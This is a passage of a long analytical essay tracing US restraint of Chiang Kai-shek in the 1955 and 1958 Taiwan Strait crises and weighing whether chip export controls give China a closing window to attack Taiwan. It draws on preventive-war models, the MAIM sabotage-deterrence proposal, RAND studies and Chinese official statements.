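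The secrecy was partly for Britain's benefit. The British had agreed to support a ceasefire proposal at the UN, as Washington understood it, in return for American silence about the islands until the Security Council acted. Britain was thus restraining the United States at Taipei's expense, much as France and Britain had pressed it to take different courses over Dien Bien Phu a year earlier. American officials lost track of what they had told each government, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, January 30, 1955, 10:45 a.m* (1955) records that they had no clear understanding of where things stood with either Chiang or the British.

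Chiang held out for a few days before giving up the Tachens, and made himself hard for the American ambassador to reach. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy* describes this as "apparent coyness". On 14 February he told a press conference that the United States had made it perfectly clear it would defend Quemoy and Matsu. Eisenhower and Dulles refused to say so in public. Washington had made the promise privately to keep its options open, but it would now be embarrassed to deny Chiang's statement.

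The evacuation carried a risk of war. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the American commander covering it would have no time to consult his superiors if Communist aircraft attacked in strength. Eisenhower approved wording that let the commander strike mainland airfields if necessary to defend his own ships, a decision Washington would not let Chiang make.

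### Chiang refuses to trade the islands for a blockade

Eisenhower soon regretted the January pledge. At a White House meeting on 1 April, Hoover noted that the United States could be drawn into a fight for the islands "whether it liked it or not" (*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)*). The new airfields would eventually give Beijing control of the air over the islands, and Radford did not think he could guarantee their defence without atomic weapons. Dulles worried that fallout over the crowded coast would turn Asian opinion against the United States and ruin any welcome Chiang might hope for on the mainland.

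Robertson and Radford flew to Taipei on 24 April with an offer. If Chiang withdrew from Quemoy and Matsu, the United States would cover the evacuation and then join him in stopping ships that carried war materials along the coast opposite Taiwan, from Swatow north to Wenchow. This would continue until Beijing had clearly given up taking Taiwan by force. They also told him that Eisenhower would no longer use American forces to defend the islands.

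The proposed blockade was meant to free the United States from defending the islands and to prevent a war, but it could easily have started one. Ambassador Karl Rankin told the envoys that the proposal "meant war", because Beijing could not accept a partial American blockade of its coast. Radford seemed to agree, and thought Communist aircraft would eventually attack American ships. The Navy's chief doubted that a blockade would work, since most of the traffic was small junks that stayed close to shore. Government lawyers doubted that the United States had the legal right to stop other countries' ships and advised against using the word "blockade".

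Chiang turned it down the same evening. He had accepted the loss of the Tachens because of the January pledge, and Washington was withdrawing it within three months. He did not believe the Americans would keep up a blockade once the British objected. He said that if he gave up Quemoy and Matsu, not even a child would believe the Americans would help him hold Taiwan. He considered it less shameful to lose the islands in battle than to leave them. Yeh then asked the envoys to keep Eisenhower's change of mind secret, because Beijing would take it as permission to attack.

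Dulles cabled Robertson that Chiang would probably gamble that Beijing would either leave the islands alone or attack Taiwan at the same time, "so that in fact we will be involved". Eisenhower was more sympathetic, and wrote to Dulles that he would have given the same answer in Chiang's place. He had hoped that Chiang might cut the garrisons to a minimum, treat the islands as outposts and stop staking his government's survival on them, but his envoys never proposed this to Chiang. The idea might have failed too, but it would at least have given Chiang an option between evacuating the islands and fighting to the death for them.

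The crisis eased for another reason. On 23 April Zhou Enlai, China's premier, offered at a conference in Bandung, Indonesia, to negotiate with the United States. Dulles was willing to discuss a ceasefire without Chiang present. He told three sceptical senators that Chiang had in effect already authorised one, because Chiang had promised in return for the treaty not to attack unless he was attacked or Washington agreed. Washington only had to find out whether Beijing would promise the same. Restraining Taipei had given Washington something to offer Beijing. American and Chinese ambassadors began meeting in Geneva that August.

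### Troops and supplies

Chiang's forces depended on American aircraft, fuel, training and money, so Washington could in practice veto any long offensive by withholding supplies. This dependence did not help Washington move him off the islands. In April 1955 Robertson told Chiang that American supplies would continue if he decided to stay and defend the islands. Cutting off supplies would also have weakened Taiwan, and it might have brought down the government that the United States was trying to protect.

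Chiang could therefore increase what Washington stood to lose by stationing troops on the offshore islands. By 1958 the Quemoy group held a third of his forces, according to CIMSEC's *Working with Dulles*, the memoir of a State Department official who worked on the crisis. The rule against stripping Taiwan of troops had evidently done little to prevent this. The islands still had little military value, but losing them would now mean losing much of an allied army, and perhaps the confidence of the rest.

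Washington shared responsibility with Chiang for this trap. When Vice President Richard Nixon asked in September 1954 why so many troops were on Quemoy, a "Mr. Dulles", probably the CIA director Allen Dulles, replied that most had gone there "largely as a result of U.S. encouragement". Radford disagreed. According to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, he said that the garrison had been about the same size since 1949, and that the recent change was in American training and aid, which had reached the islands only in 1953. By either account, Washington had helped to make the islands harder to abandon.

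Chiang did sometimes give up an island when told that no help was coming. Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* describes how Chiang evacuated Nanji, a more isolated island, in early 1955 after Washington said it would not help defend it. He had far more at stake on Quemoy and Matsu, and he had publicly sworn to hold them.

### The 1958 crisis and the nuclear plans

The shelling of Quemoy resumed on 23 August 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* reports that Chiang asked the next day what the Americans would do, and soon afterwards warned them of a "creeping interdiction" by guns and torpedo boats. Eisenhower had told him in April 1955 not to expect American forces. Washington now gave Chiang the support he had gambled on, announcing in a statement on the American Presidency Project site that Congress had authorised the president to protect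 "related positions such as Quemoy and Matsu".

The most detailed account of what might have followed is a study that Morton Halperin, then a Harvard academic and consultant, wrote for RAND in 1966. The government censored its passages on nuclear weapons, but Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, had copied the full text. He put it online in 2017, and few people noticed until he gave it to the New York Times in 2021. *Daniel Ellsberg Makes New Unauthorized Disclosure*, a page on his website, presents the uncensored version. The History News Network's *Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958* reports that, in the previously censored pages, American military leaders pressed to use nuclear weapons first against China while accepting that the Soviet Union might retaliate and millions might die.

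Eisenhower resisted some of this by ordering his forces to use conventional weapons first and keeping the decision on nuclear weapons for himself. But his forces were trained and equipped mainly for nuclear war. Halperin told the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, that the Joint Chiefs kept reminding Eisenhower they could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. Halperin's study found that Eisenhower's advisers had little doubt he would approve nuclear use if the need arose, and that the United States came "fairly close" to it.

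Halperin now goes further and says that only Beijing's decision not to invade Quemoy prevented a nuclear war. That is harder to prove, because Eisenhower never had to choose whether to use nuclear weapons, and Beijing may not have planned an invasion. Halperin's own study describes the shelling as an attempt to find out what American policy was. Still, a president with a few hours' worth of usable conventional options would have had very little room to be cautious.

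Halperin also criticized the reason for taking the risk. He wrote that officials could not easily judge the political damage from losing territory with little military value, so they chose to "play it safe" by overestimating the damage. This helped Chiang, who had always argued that Taiwan's morale depended on the islands.

Like the United States, the Soviet Union risked being drawn into a war by an ally it did not fully control. Mao Zedong had not told Soviet leaders about his decisions on the shelling, and they feared that he would provoke a nuclear war. Washington assumed that the Soviet Union would respond to a nuclear attack on China with nuclear weapons.

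### The October communiqué

With the shelling reduced, Dulles flew to Taipei in October to get Chiang to promise publicly that the Nationalist government would "never itself initiate war". His drafting papers included West Germany's 1954 pledge not to reunify the country by force. Chiang's side proposed "general war" instead of "war", which would have left room for smaller wars. Dulles refused, and they dropped the phrase. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows that Chiang's negotiators also rejected a sentence saying that they had no military bases for attacking the mainland. They got Dulles to agree that, "under present conditions", defending Quemoy and Matsu was closely related to defending Taiwan.

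Both sides made concessions in the communiqué. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles, Chiang Agree Not to Use Force Against China Mainland* (1958) reported it as a public renunciation of force and said Chiang would rely on peaceful means to free the mainland. Dulles added that the United States would not tolerate attacks on the Chinese Communists. Chiang's officials immediately began to explain the promise away. On 1 November, the American embassy reported in the Digital Archive's *Telegram No. 707 from Taipei to the Secretary of State* (1958) that they were telling the press he had not renounced force unconditionally. They said force was merely not the "principal means" of recovering the mainland, so a counterattack in support of an uprising there would still be allowed. The communiqué made it harder for Chiang to claim American backing for an invasion, but it didn't change his aims.

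Washington might also have used the moment to shrink the garrisons. In October, Time magazine reported that Dulles would probably discuss a version of Eisenhower's old idea that Chiang thin out his troops in exchange for more American non-nuclear firepower. By then the Americans had spent four years trying to solve a problem they could have limited in 1954, when they were telling Chiang to stay.

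### Did the treaty control Chiang or entangle Washington?

In *Powerplay*, the political scientist Victor Cha argues that the United States built its Asian alliances partly to control its allies. He uses the term "powerplay" for a stronger state forming an unequal alliance to gain as much control as it can over the weaker one's actions. Washington wanted to contain the Soviet Union, but also to stop fiercely anti-communist leaders such as Chiang and South Korea's Syngman Rhee from dragging it into a larger war. This helps explain why it signed separate treaties in Asia instead of creating another NATO. FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018) summarises his argument that a multilateral pact would have diluted American control, and that Chiang and Rhee were already trying to combine their efforts.

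The documents support Cha's argument about attacks on the mainland. The notes gave Washington a veto, Dulles used it, and Chiang complied. Dulles's remark to the senators also suggests he saw the promise of restraint as part of what Taipei gave in return for the treaty. Without a treaty, Washington could still have used supplies as leverage, but it would have had no agreement to cite.

The alliance also entangled Washington over islands of little value, but the treaty's wording was not the cause, since it left the islands out. Washington became committed through a resolution that named no islands, a secret pledge, its own advice to Chiang to stay, and the belief that losing Quemoy would ruin Taiwan. Chiang encouraged that belief and made it more plausible by putting so many troops at risk. The 1958 crisis came close to entrapment, although Beijing fired first and the United States never joined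 the fighting. A patron can forbid an attack far more easily than it can make an ally give up an exposed position, because it can veto an attack by doing nothing. To make Chiang withdraw, Washington had to threaten to abandon him, and he did not believe it would.

### Restraint without a treaty

Washington has none of these formal controls today. The treaty and the notes ended in 1980, and the Taiwan Relations Act places no duties on Taipei. The United States no longer bases a fighter wing or a large advisory mission on the island, so an attack would put fewer American lives at immediate risk, but fewer American officers are in daily contact with Taiwan's forces. Washington can still delay arms sales, warn Taipei in private or criticise it in public, but it has no right to be consulted before Taipei acts.

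Taiwan's aims have also changed, since Chiang wanted to retake China and Taiwan's elected leaders have no such plan. The danger now is more likely to come from a political step that Beijing treats as a move towards independence, like Lee Teng-hui's trip to Cornell. A promise about the use of force would not cover a speech or a referendum. Voters who would suffer in a war may restrain a reckless president better than a note from Washington could, but they can also elect a successor who rejects that president's private assurances. Chiang was easier to bargain with, although Robertson warned in 1955 that even he had less control over his cabinet and party than outsiders thought.

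Taiwan still holds Quemoy and Matsu, and Halperin thinks Beijing might begin an offensive by seizing them. American policy towards the islands is about as vague as it was in 1958. But Washington now mainly fears losing the chip factories on Taiwan itself. Chiang had to send troops to Quemoy to make it matter to the Americans, whereas the factories matter to them without any attempt at entrapment. In the 1950s Taipei needed American supplies and had little to offer in return. Now the United States depends on Taiwan too, so a threat to leave Taipei to face the consequences of its own actions would be even less credible than it was in 1955.

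## Chip controls and the argument that China has a closing window on Taiwan

Some analysts now fear that China will attack Taiwan before American-led chip controls leave it too far behind in AI. Chiang Kai-shek reasoned similarly in 1955, when Dulles told him that Beijing's growing air power gave him no right to strike first. For China to attack for this reason, the controls would have to hold it back, AI would have to matter a great deal for military power, and China's leaders would have to believe both. They would also have to think that a war over Taiwan would help, which is far from obvious.

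### When a weakening state gains by fighting

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance to divide whatever is in dispute. Part of his answer was that a rising state can promise to treat a weakening rival generously, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell extended this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, fast shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

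In a simple example, two states dispute a prize that is worth 1 − δ to its holder in each period. Both value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and 1, so holding the prize forever is worth 1. With δ = 0.9, a tenth of that value comes now and the rest later. The weakening state would win a war today with probability p, and a war next period with the lower probability p′. The winner keeps the prize forever, and fighting reduces the weakening state's payoff by c, measured in the same units as the prize. Fighting today is therefore worth p − c to it.

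Waiting looks best if the rising state concedes the whole prize for today, which is worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, the rising state only has to match what its rival could get by fighting then. That is p′ − c, or zero if the cost of war exceeds the chance of winning. The weakening state does better by fighting now if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p′ − c)

The table sets p at 0.6 and p′ at 0.3.

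| Case | War now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap war, fast decline (c = 0.1, δ = 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.28 | War |
| Costly war, fast decline (c = 0.6, δ = 0.9) | 0.00 | 0.10 | Waiting |
| Cheap war, slow decline (c = 0.1, δ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Waiting |

When the decline is fast, the weakening state should fight if the cost of war is below 0.5, but not if it is above. When the cost is low, even a small expected loss of strength is reason enough to fight. At a cost of 0.1, the state should fight if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.54. In the last row, half of the prize's value comes before the balance shifts, so the rising state has time to offer its rival enough to prevent war. This is why Benson and Smith expect allies to build up their strength slowly.

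If China is the weakening state, the AI coalition affects both sides of the inequality. Allied pledges to help defend Taiwan make war less attractive to China by raising c, but allied chip denial may make waiting less attractive by lowering p′. The most dangerous combination would be strict chip controls and doubtful pledges, and the coalition's formal commitments lean toward it. American forces in the region partly offset this danger, because Beijing has to expect that they might fight even without firm pledges.

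The model leaves out Taiwan's own choices and treats the island as a prize. It also assumes that the weakening state can later get only what it could win by force, whereas Beijing has long hoped to gain Taiwan through trade and political pressure. If Beijing still thinks that might work, waiting is worth more to it than the formula implies. But waiting may also be worth less, because nobody is offering Beijing all of Taiwan today. A real war might not settle the matter for good, and a failed invasion could speed up the decline it was meant to prevent. Most importantly, p′ and c are beliefs held by a few people in Beijing, and outsiders can only guess at them.

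### From the October 2022 controls to the November 2026 rule

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The administration's first broad chip controls followed a month later. Nvidia responded with slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and a second set of rules in October 2023 restricted those too. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May.

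Trump's own policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and that summer it let them resume. In December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls the policy a "tech détente" and thinks Beijing's restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need, frightened Washington into it.

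Bresnick reports that, as of June 2026, the Chinese government had not approved any H200 imports. It had told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and was considering allowing H200 imports only for advanced research.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy top Nvidia chips could also rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models this way. On 16 November 2026, as Trump prepared to meet Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules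 as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the first estimates of the rule's effects, made by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have reached China despite the controls.

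In the model's terms, the H200 sales were a concession to the weakening side, and the November rule partly reversed it within a year. Fearon's commitment problem applies here too, because Washington cannot credibly promise to keep selling. Bresnick argues that Beijing knows the United States could cut it off at any time. Because the sales may not last, they give Beijing less reason to wait than a lasting concession would.

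### From silicon shield to silicon magnet

The silicon shield works only while both China and the United States need Taiwan's chips. In *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph for the US Army War College, McKinney and Harris (2024) argue that the controls have broken the Chinese half of the shield. China would now lose less if a war destroyed TSMC, because it is already losing access to TSMC's best chips and can make more of the older kinds at home. If McKinney and Harris are right, chip controls lower c as well as p′, which pushes towards war on both sides of the inequality.

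They go further and argue that the controls have turned the shield into a "Silicon Magnet" by giving China a reason to seize the factories. If China can neither make advanced chips nor buy them, it may decide to take the factories that produce them. They think the United States should have kept China dependent on Taiwanese chips for as long as possible, because "deterrence is more important than competition".

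The claim about seizure is the weaker of the two, because captured factories would probably soon stop working, if they survived the fighting at all. A modern chip factory depends on American, Dutch and Japanese companies for parts, chemicals and constant servicing, and those companies' governments already forbid them to sell China much of this equipment in peacetime. A head of Taiwan's intelligence service said in 2022 that China could not make captured factories produce chips. McKinney and Harris call this sort of confidence naive. They point out that a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workers had already moved to China, that Beijing could bribe or coerce many of the rest, and that other countries might prefer trading with captured factories to going without chips. All of that may be true, but engineers cannot replace the foreign suppliers.

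McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to show that it could and would destroy its chip factories if China invaded, so that Beijing would gain nothing by seizing them. Taiwanese officials have said that they have no such plan, and the defence minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the factories either. They have reason to reject the idea, because a promise to destroy Taiwan's main industry would not reassure its voters and might remove one of the reasons the United States has to come to its aid.

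The H200 sales could restore some of the shield, since TSMC makes the H200. A Chinese lab that trains its models on Nvidia chips needs Taiwan's factories to stay open, whether it buys the chips or rents them abroad. By this reasoning, the 2026 easing made war slightly less attractive to Beijing, and the November rule made it slightly more attractive.

Bresnick opposes the sales out of concern that China will grow strong enough to attack when it likes. Thousands of procurement documents show the Chinese military asking for AI to find targets, coordinate drone swarms and advise commanders, often using American-designed chips. The documents also repeatedly name DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia hardware. McKinney and Harris worry instead that China will attack because it expects to grow weaker. Selling chips reduces that danger but may increase the one that concerns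 Bresnick. The preventive-war model doesn't cover Bresnick's concern, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether the sales are wise.

### A window for cutting off American chips

Beijing might also attack to deny the chips to the United States, an aim it could achieve even if the factories were destroyed. *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the American lead in AI is narrow and depends largely on chips from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might try to stop the supply. A war that ruined TSMC would hurt everyone, but it might hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which already make do with fewer advanced chips.

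This window closes as chip production moves out of Taiwan. TSMC has promised more than $100 billion to expand in Arizona, but many of the chips it makes there still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to memory and makes them usable. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. An attack would therefore do the most damage to American AI in the next few years, and less each year after that.

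Several political and military dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the year of what may be his last party congress as leader. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Xi could have the forces ready without deciding to invade, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list reasons for him to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals in the armed forces.

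McKinney and Harris also describe a closing window, but they mean the military balance and hardly mention AI. They believe China has an advantage near its own coast in the 2020s and will lose it by about 2030. By then the United States expects to have around 100 new B-21 bombers, which could sink ships in the strait from long range, and higher defence spending in Japan and Taiwan should have strengthened their forces. They put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the top of the 51 to 80 percent range, although only 10 percent of the specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion likely. If the danger comes from the military balance, relaxing the chip controls would do little to reduce it.

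Both windows look less urgent if China can catch up in chips. It is a long way behind. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. McKinney and Harris expect China to stay roughly at the 5-nanometre level until it has rebuilt the supply chain for the most advanced chipmaking machines, which could take until 2030 or longer. They think China could plausibly catch up after that. A government that expects its weakness to be temporary, with p′ low for a few years and then recovering, has good reason to wait.

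Chips also probably would not decide whether China attacks. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will remain the main consideration. McKinney and Harris partly agree. Two of their four causes are the breakdown of the old understandings about "one China" and the slowing of China's economy, which may push the Communist Party to rely more on nationalism. They expect a war to begin with a political crisis, probably the second or third in quick succession. In that case, the main effect of chip controls would be to make Chinese leaders slightly more or less willing to take a risk once a crisis had started.

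To their credit, McKinney and Harris list nine signs to look for in the mid-2020s that would test their forecast, such as renewed Chinese optimism about peaceful unification, or Chinese military spending that slows along with the economy. Three would lower their confidence in the forecast, and five would refute it. They also wrote that a war between Iran and the United States and Israel might force Beijing to decide quickly whether to move on Taiwan while Washington was busy. Such a war came in 2026, and China did not invade. This is some evidence that Beijing is not simply waiting for the United States to be distracted, though one missed opportunity does not refute a ten-year forecast.

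### Sabotage instead of invasion

A state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project can attack the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this possibility already restrains the great powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one country races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals face disaster whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it against them. On their account, the rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and because every country can expect this, none should try to build superintelligence.

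Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. A state first spies on what a rival is building, then uses hackers or bribed insiders to quietly sabotage its training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that fails, the state can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing will rarely be necessary, because the earlier steps are cheap and effective. They doubt that anyone can protect a large data centre, since building one underground would take several times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

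If the paper is right, Beijing has less reason to invade Taiwan. Sabotaging a training run is far easier than an invasion, and it would set back the project that China fears without starting a war over the island. But the paper lists chip factories among the targets for covert sabotage, and most of the important ones are in Taiwan. American companies are also building large data centres in partner countries, and these would become targets too. An ally that hosted one could be attacked over an American project that it had no part in and could not stop.

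Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. It is much harder to tell when an AI project has become too dangerous to allow, or whether a training run failed because of sabotage or a bug. Hendrycks and colleagues see some of this uncertainty as useful cover for the saboteur, but it also makes the threat of sabotage hard to interpret. They propose remedies including an agreed ladder of responses, inspections, and remote data centres, so that an attack would spare cities. All of these need a fair amount of trust between governments that are threatening to sabotage each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack altogether and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

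Researchers disagree more sharply about whether to protect data centres at all. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, since a country whose project was safe from sabotage might race ahead. RAND researchers instead recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attack would be less likely to work. Clark (2025) quotes this advice in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic. The preventive-war model supports RAND only on whether to strike today, because a strike that will probably fail has a low p. But better protection also makes it harder to stop a rival later, which lowers p′. Countries that can see a rival building this protection may therefore have a reason to strike before it is finished.

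### Why a nuclear-armed rival might hold back

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct attempt to estimate the danger of preventive war over AI. They work through three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

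That second finding fits poorly with the argument about Taiwan, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. It suggests that the greater danger may come from a leader that already has AGI and wants to keep others from catching up. If the United States reached AGI first, the coalition's own leader would be the state tempted to strike, and its allies would have to worry about Washington's intentions as well as Beijing's.

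According to Clark, the RAND study looks at the size and speed of the expected shift in power, whether an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Most of these correspond to terms in the model, but the last does not, because the model assumes that a stronger rival will take everything it can. If Beijing thought that a stronger United States would leave it alone, even a large shift in power would give it little reason to fight. American assurances about Taiwan's status might therefore do as much to avert a preventive war as any change in the chip rules.

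In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they cannot be sure that an attack would end the other side's programme. In the model, the risk of nuclear war makes the cost of fighting, c, enormous, and once c is high enough, no decline in power can justify war.

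They find this only partly reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also think an AI race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to become a war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win.

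The worst fear is that AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving its nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a chapter for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They reply that in a crisis even an unfounded fear could make leaders quick to fire.

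There is some historical support for both views. In the early 1960s, before China had nuclear weapons, the United States seriously considered attacking its nuclear programme but did not, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. If Washington held back from attacking a much weaker country that was about to get the bomb, Beijing has better reasons not to attack the United States over data centres. It has less reason to hold back from attacking Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and which Beijing could hope Washington would not defend. The risk of American retaliation that protects data centres in Virginia protects Taiwan only as far as Beijing believes the United States would help it.

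### Faster AI and the gap with China

AI has advanced quickly since most of these arguments appeared. AI agents now play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the beginning of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own development. This supports the window argument by making a large, sudden shift in power more plausible and leaving less time for the kind of bargain in the last row of the table. It also weakens one reason for calm, because leaders will find it harder to dismiss powerful AI as science fiction.

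Very fast AI progress would make Taiwan a poor target. An invasion would stop the supply of new chips without touching the ones already in American data centres. If a decisive breakthrough were only months away, the United States could probably reach it with the chips it had, and Beijing would have started a war without preventing it. Sabotage would make more sense. If the breakthrough is ten years away, factories in Arizona and China will have reduced both countries' dependence on Taiwan before it arrives. Attacking Taiwan to slow American AI makes sense only between these two cases, when the outcome still depends on several more years of Taiwanese chips and other countries cannot yet replace them. That period may exist, but it is shorter than the phrase "closing window" suggests, and nobody in Beijing can know when it begins or ends.

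Even a country that wins the race to AGI may not gain much power at first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the country would still need to turn it into wealth and weapons and might find that too expensive or impractical for some purposes. The slower that conversion is, the more time a rival has to respond by means other than war.

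The evidence on the gap between American and Chinese AI is mixed. In August 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put the best Chinese models only a few months behind their American competitors, even though Chinese companies had far fewer advanced chips. Access to rented and smuggled Nvidia chips helps explain this. So does better engineering. In late 2024 DeepSeek matched leading models with far fewer chips than its competitors used. As long as the gap stays at a few months, Beijing has little reason to think it is falling permanently behind.

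Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it does not think it is about to lose the AI race for lack of chips. If it did, it would surely have bought every H200 on offer, but it spent the first half of 2026 hesitating. It could hesitate partly because its companies were renting chips abroad. The November rule threatens that access, and AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese companies may respond by training their models at home and running them overseas. If they keep up after the February 2027 deadline, it will be hard to argue that chip controls are closing any window. If they fall well behind, there will be better evidence for that argument than there has been so far, and Washington will need to think harder about what it can offer Beijing in return for holding off on Taiwan.

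## How Chinese officials and scholars read the technology controls

Chip controls give Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan early only if China's leaders believe the controls are making their country permanently weaker. Outsiders cannot observe those beliefs, so analysts look for evidence of them in what Chinese officials and scholars write. In public texts, these writers often express anger about containment and occasionally admit weakness. They also express confidence that China will overcome the pressure, and they do not connect chips with the timing of a war.

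### Containment and self-reliance in official language

In March 2023, five months after Washington's first broad chip controls, Xi Jinping told political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023) noted in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* that Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned that there "surely will be conflict and confrontation" if Washington did not hit the brakes.

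Foreign reporters disagreed about what had angered Xi. Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China* connected the remark to restrictions on technology, while an account in the Rockbridge Report (2023) attributed it to frustration over technology, Taiwan and regional military blocs. Xi mentioned none of these in the remark itself. In the official Chinese account, 央视网's *正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), it is part of a review of the previous five years that also covers the pandemic and a slowing economy. Xi went on to list what China had achieved anyway, including average growth of 5.2 percent a year. He predicted that the dangers would become more numerous and more severe, and told his audience to stay calm and keep working towards the existing goals. He does not sound as if he thought time was running out, although he probably would not have told an audience of businesspeople if he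 did.

Chinese officials use two stock phrases when discussing the controls. "Stranglehold" technologies are those that foreigners could cut off, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. "Small yard, high fence" was Jake Sullivan's description of strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, and Chinese officials now use it as an accusation. When the Netherlands tightened its rules on chipmaking machines in 2023, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries into suppressing China's chip industry, even at the expense of its allies' interests.

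The most candid official statement is in the Chinese government's May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. In the Chinese text, the government concedes that others still control some of China's key technologies and that the foundations of the economic recovery are not yet firm. The official English version omits both admissions.

The drafters list foreign control of technology as a domestic risk, alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents and violent crime. In a separate passage about pressure from abroad, they accuse outside forces of playing the "Taiwan card". They also complain that certain countries are strengthening military alliances in Asia and recruiting partners into exclusive blocs. They clearly believe that a coalition is forming against China, but they call China's rise unstoppable and do not present the country's dependence on foreign chips as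 a reason to hurry.

China's new five-year plan, adopted in 2026, also suggests that the government is planning for the long term. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. They also call for education, science and the training of skilled people to advance together. Lu Jianjun, the Party secretary of Xi'an Jiaotong University, told Guo (郭, 2026) that companies should lead more of this training so that research reaches industry faster. Such a programme takes many years to produce results, and a war over Taiwan would badly disrupt it. This is only modest evidence of patience, since governments often train engineers and prepare for war at the same time.

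### Three readings of the technology contest

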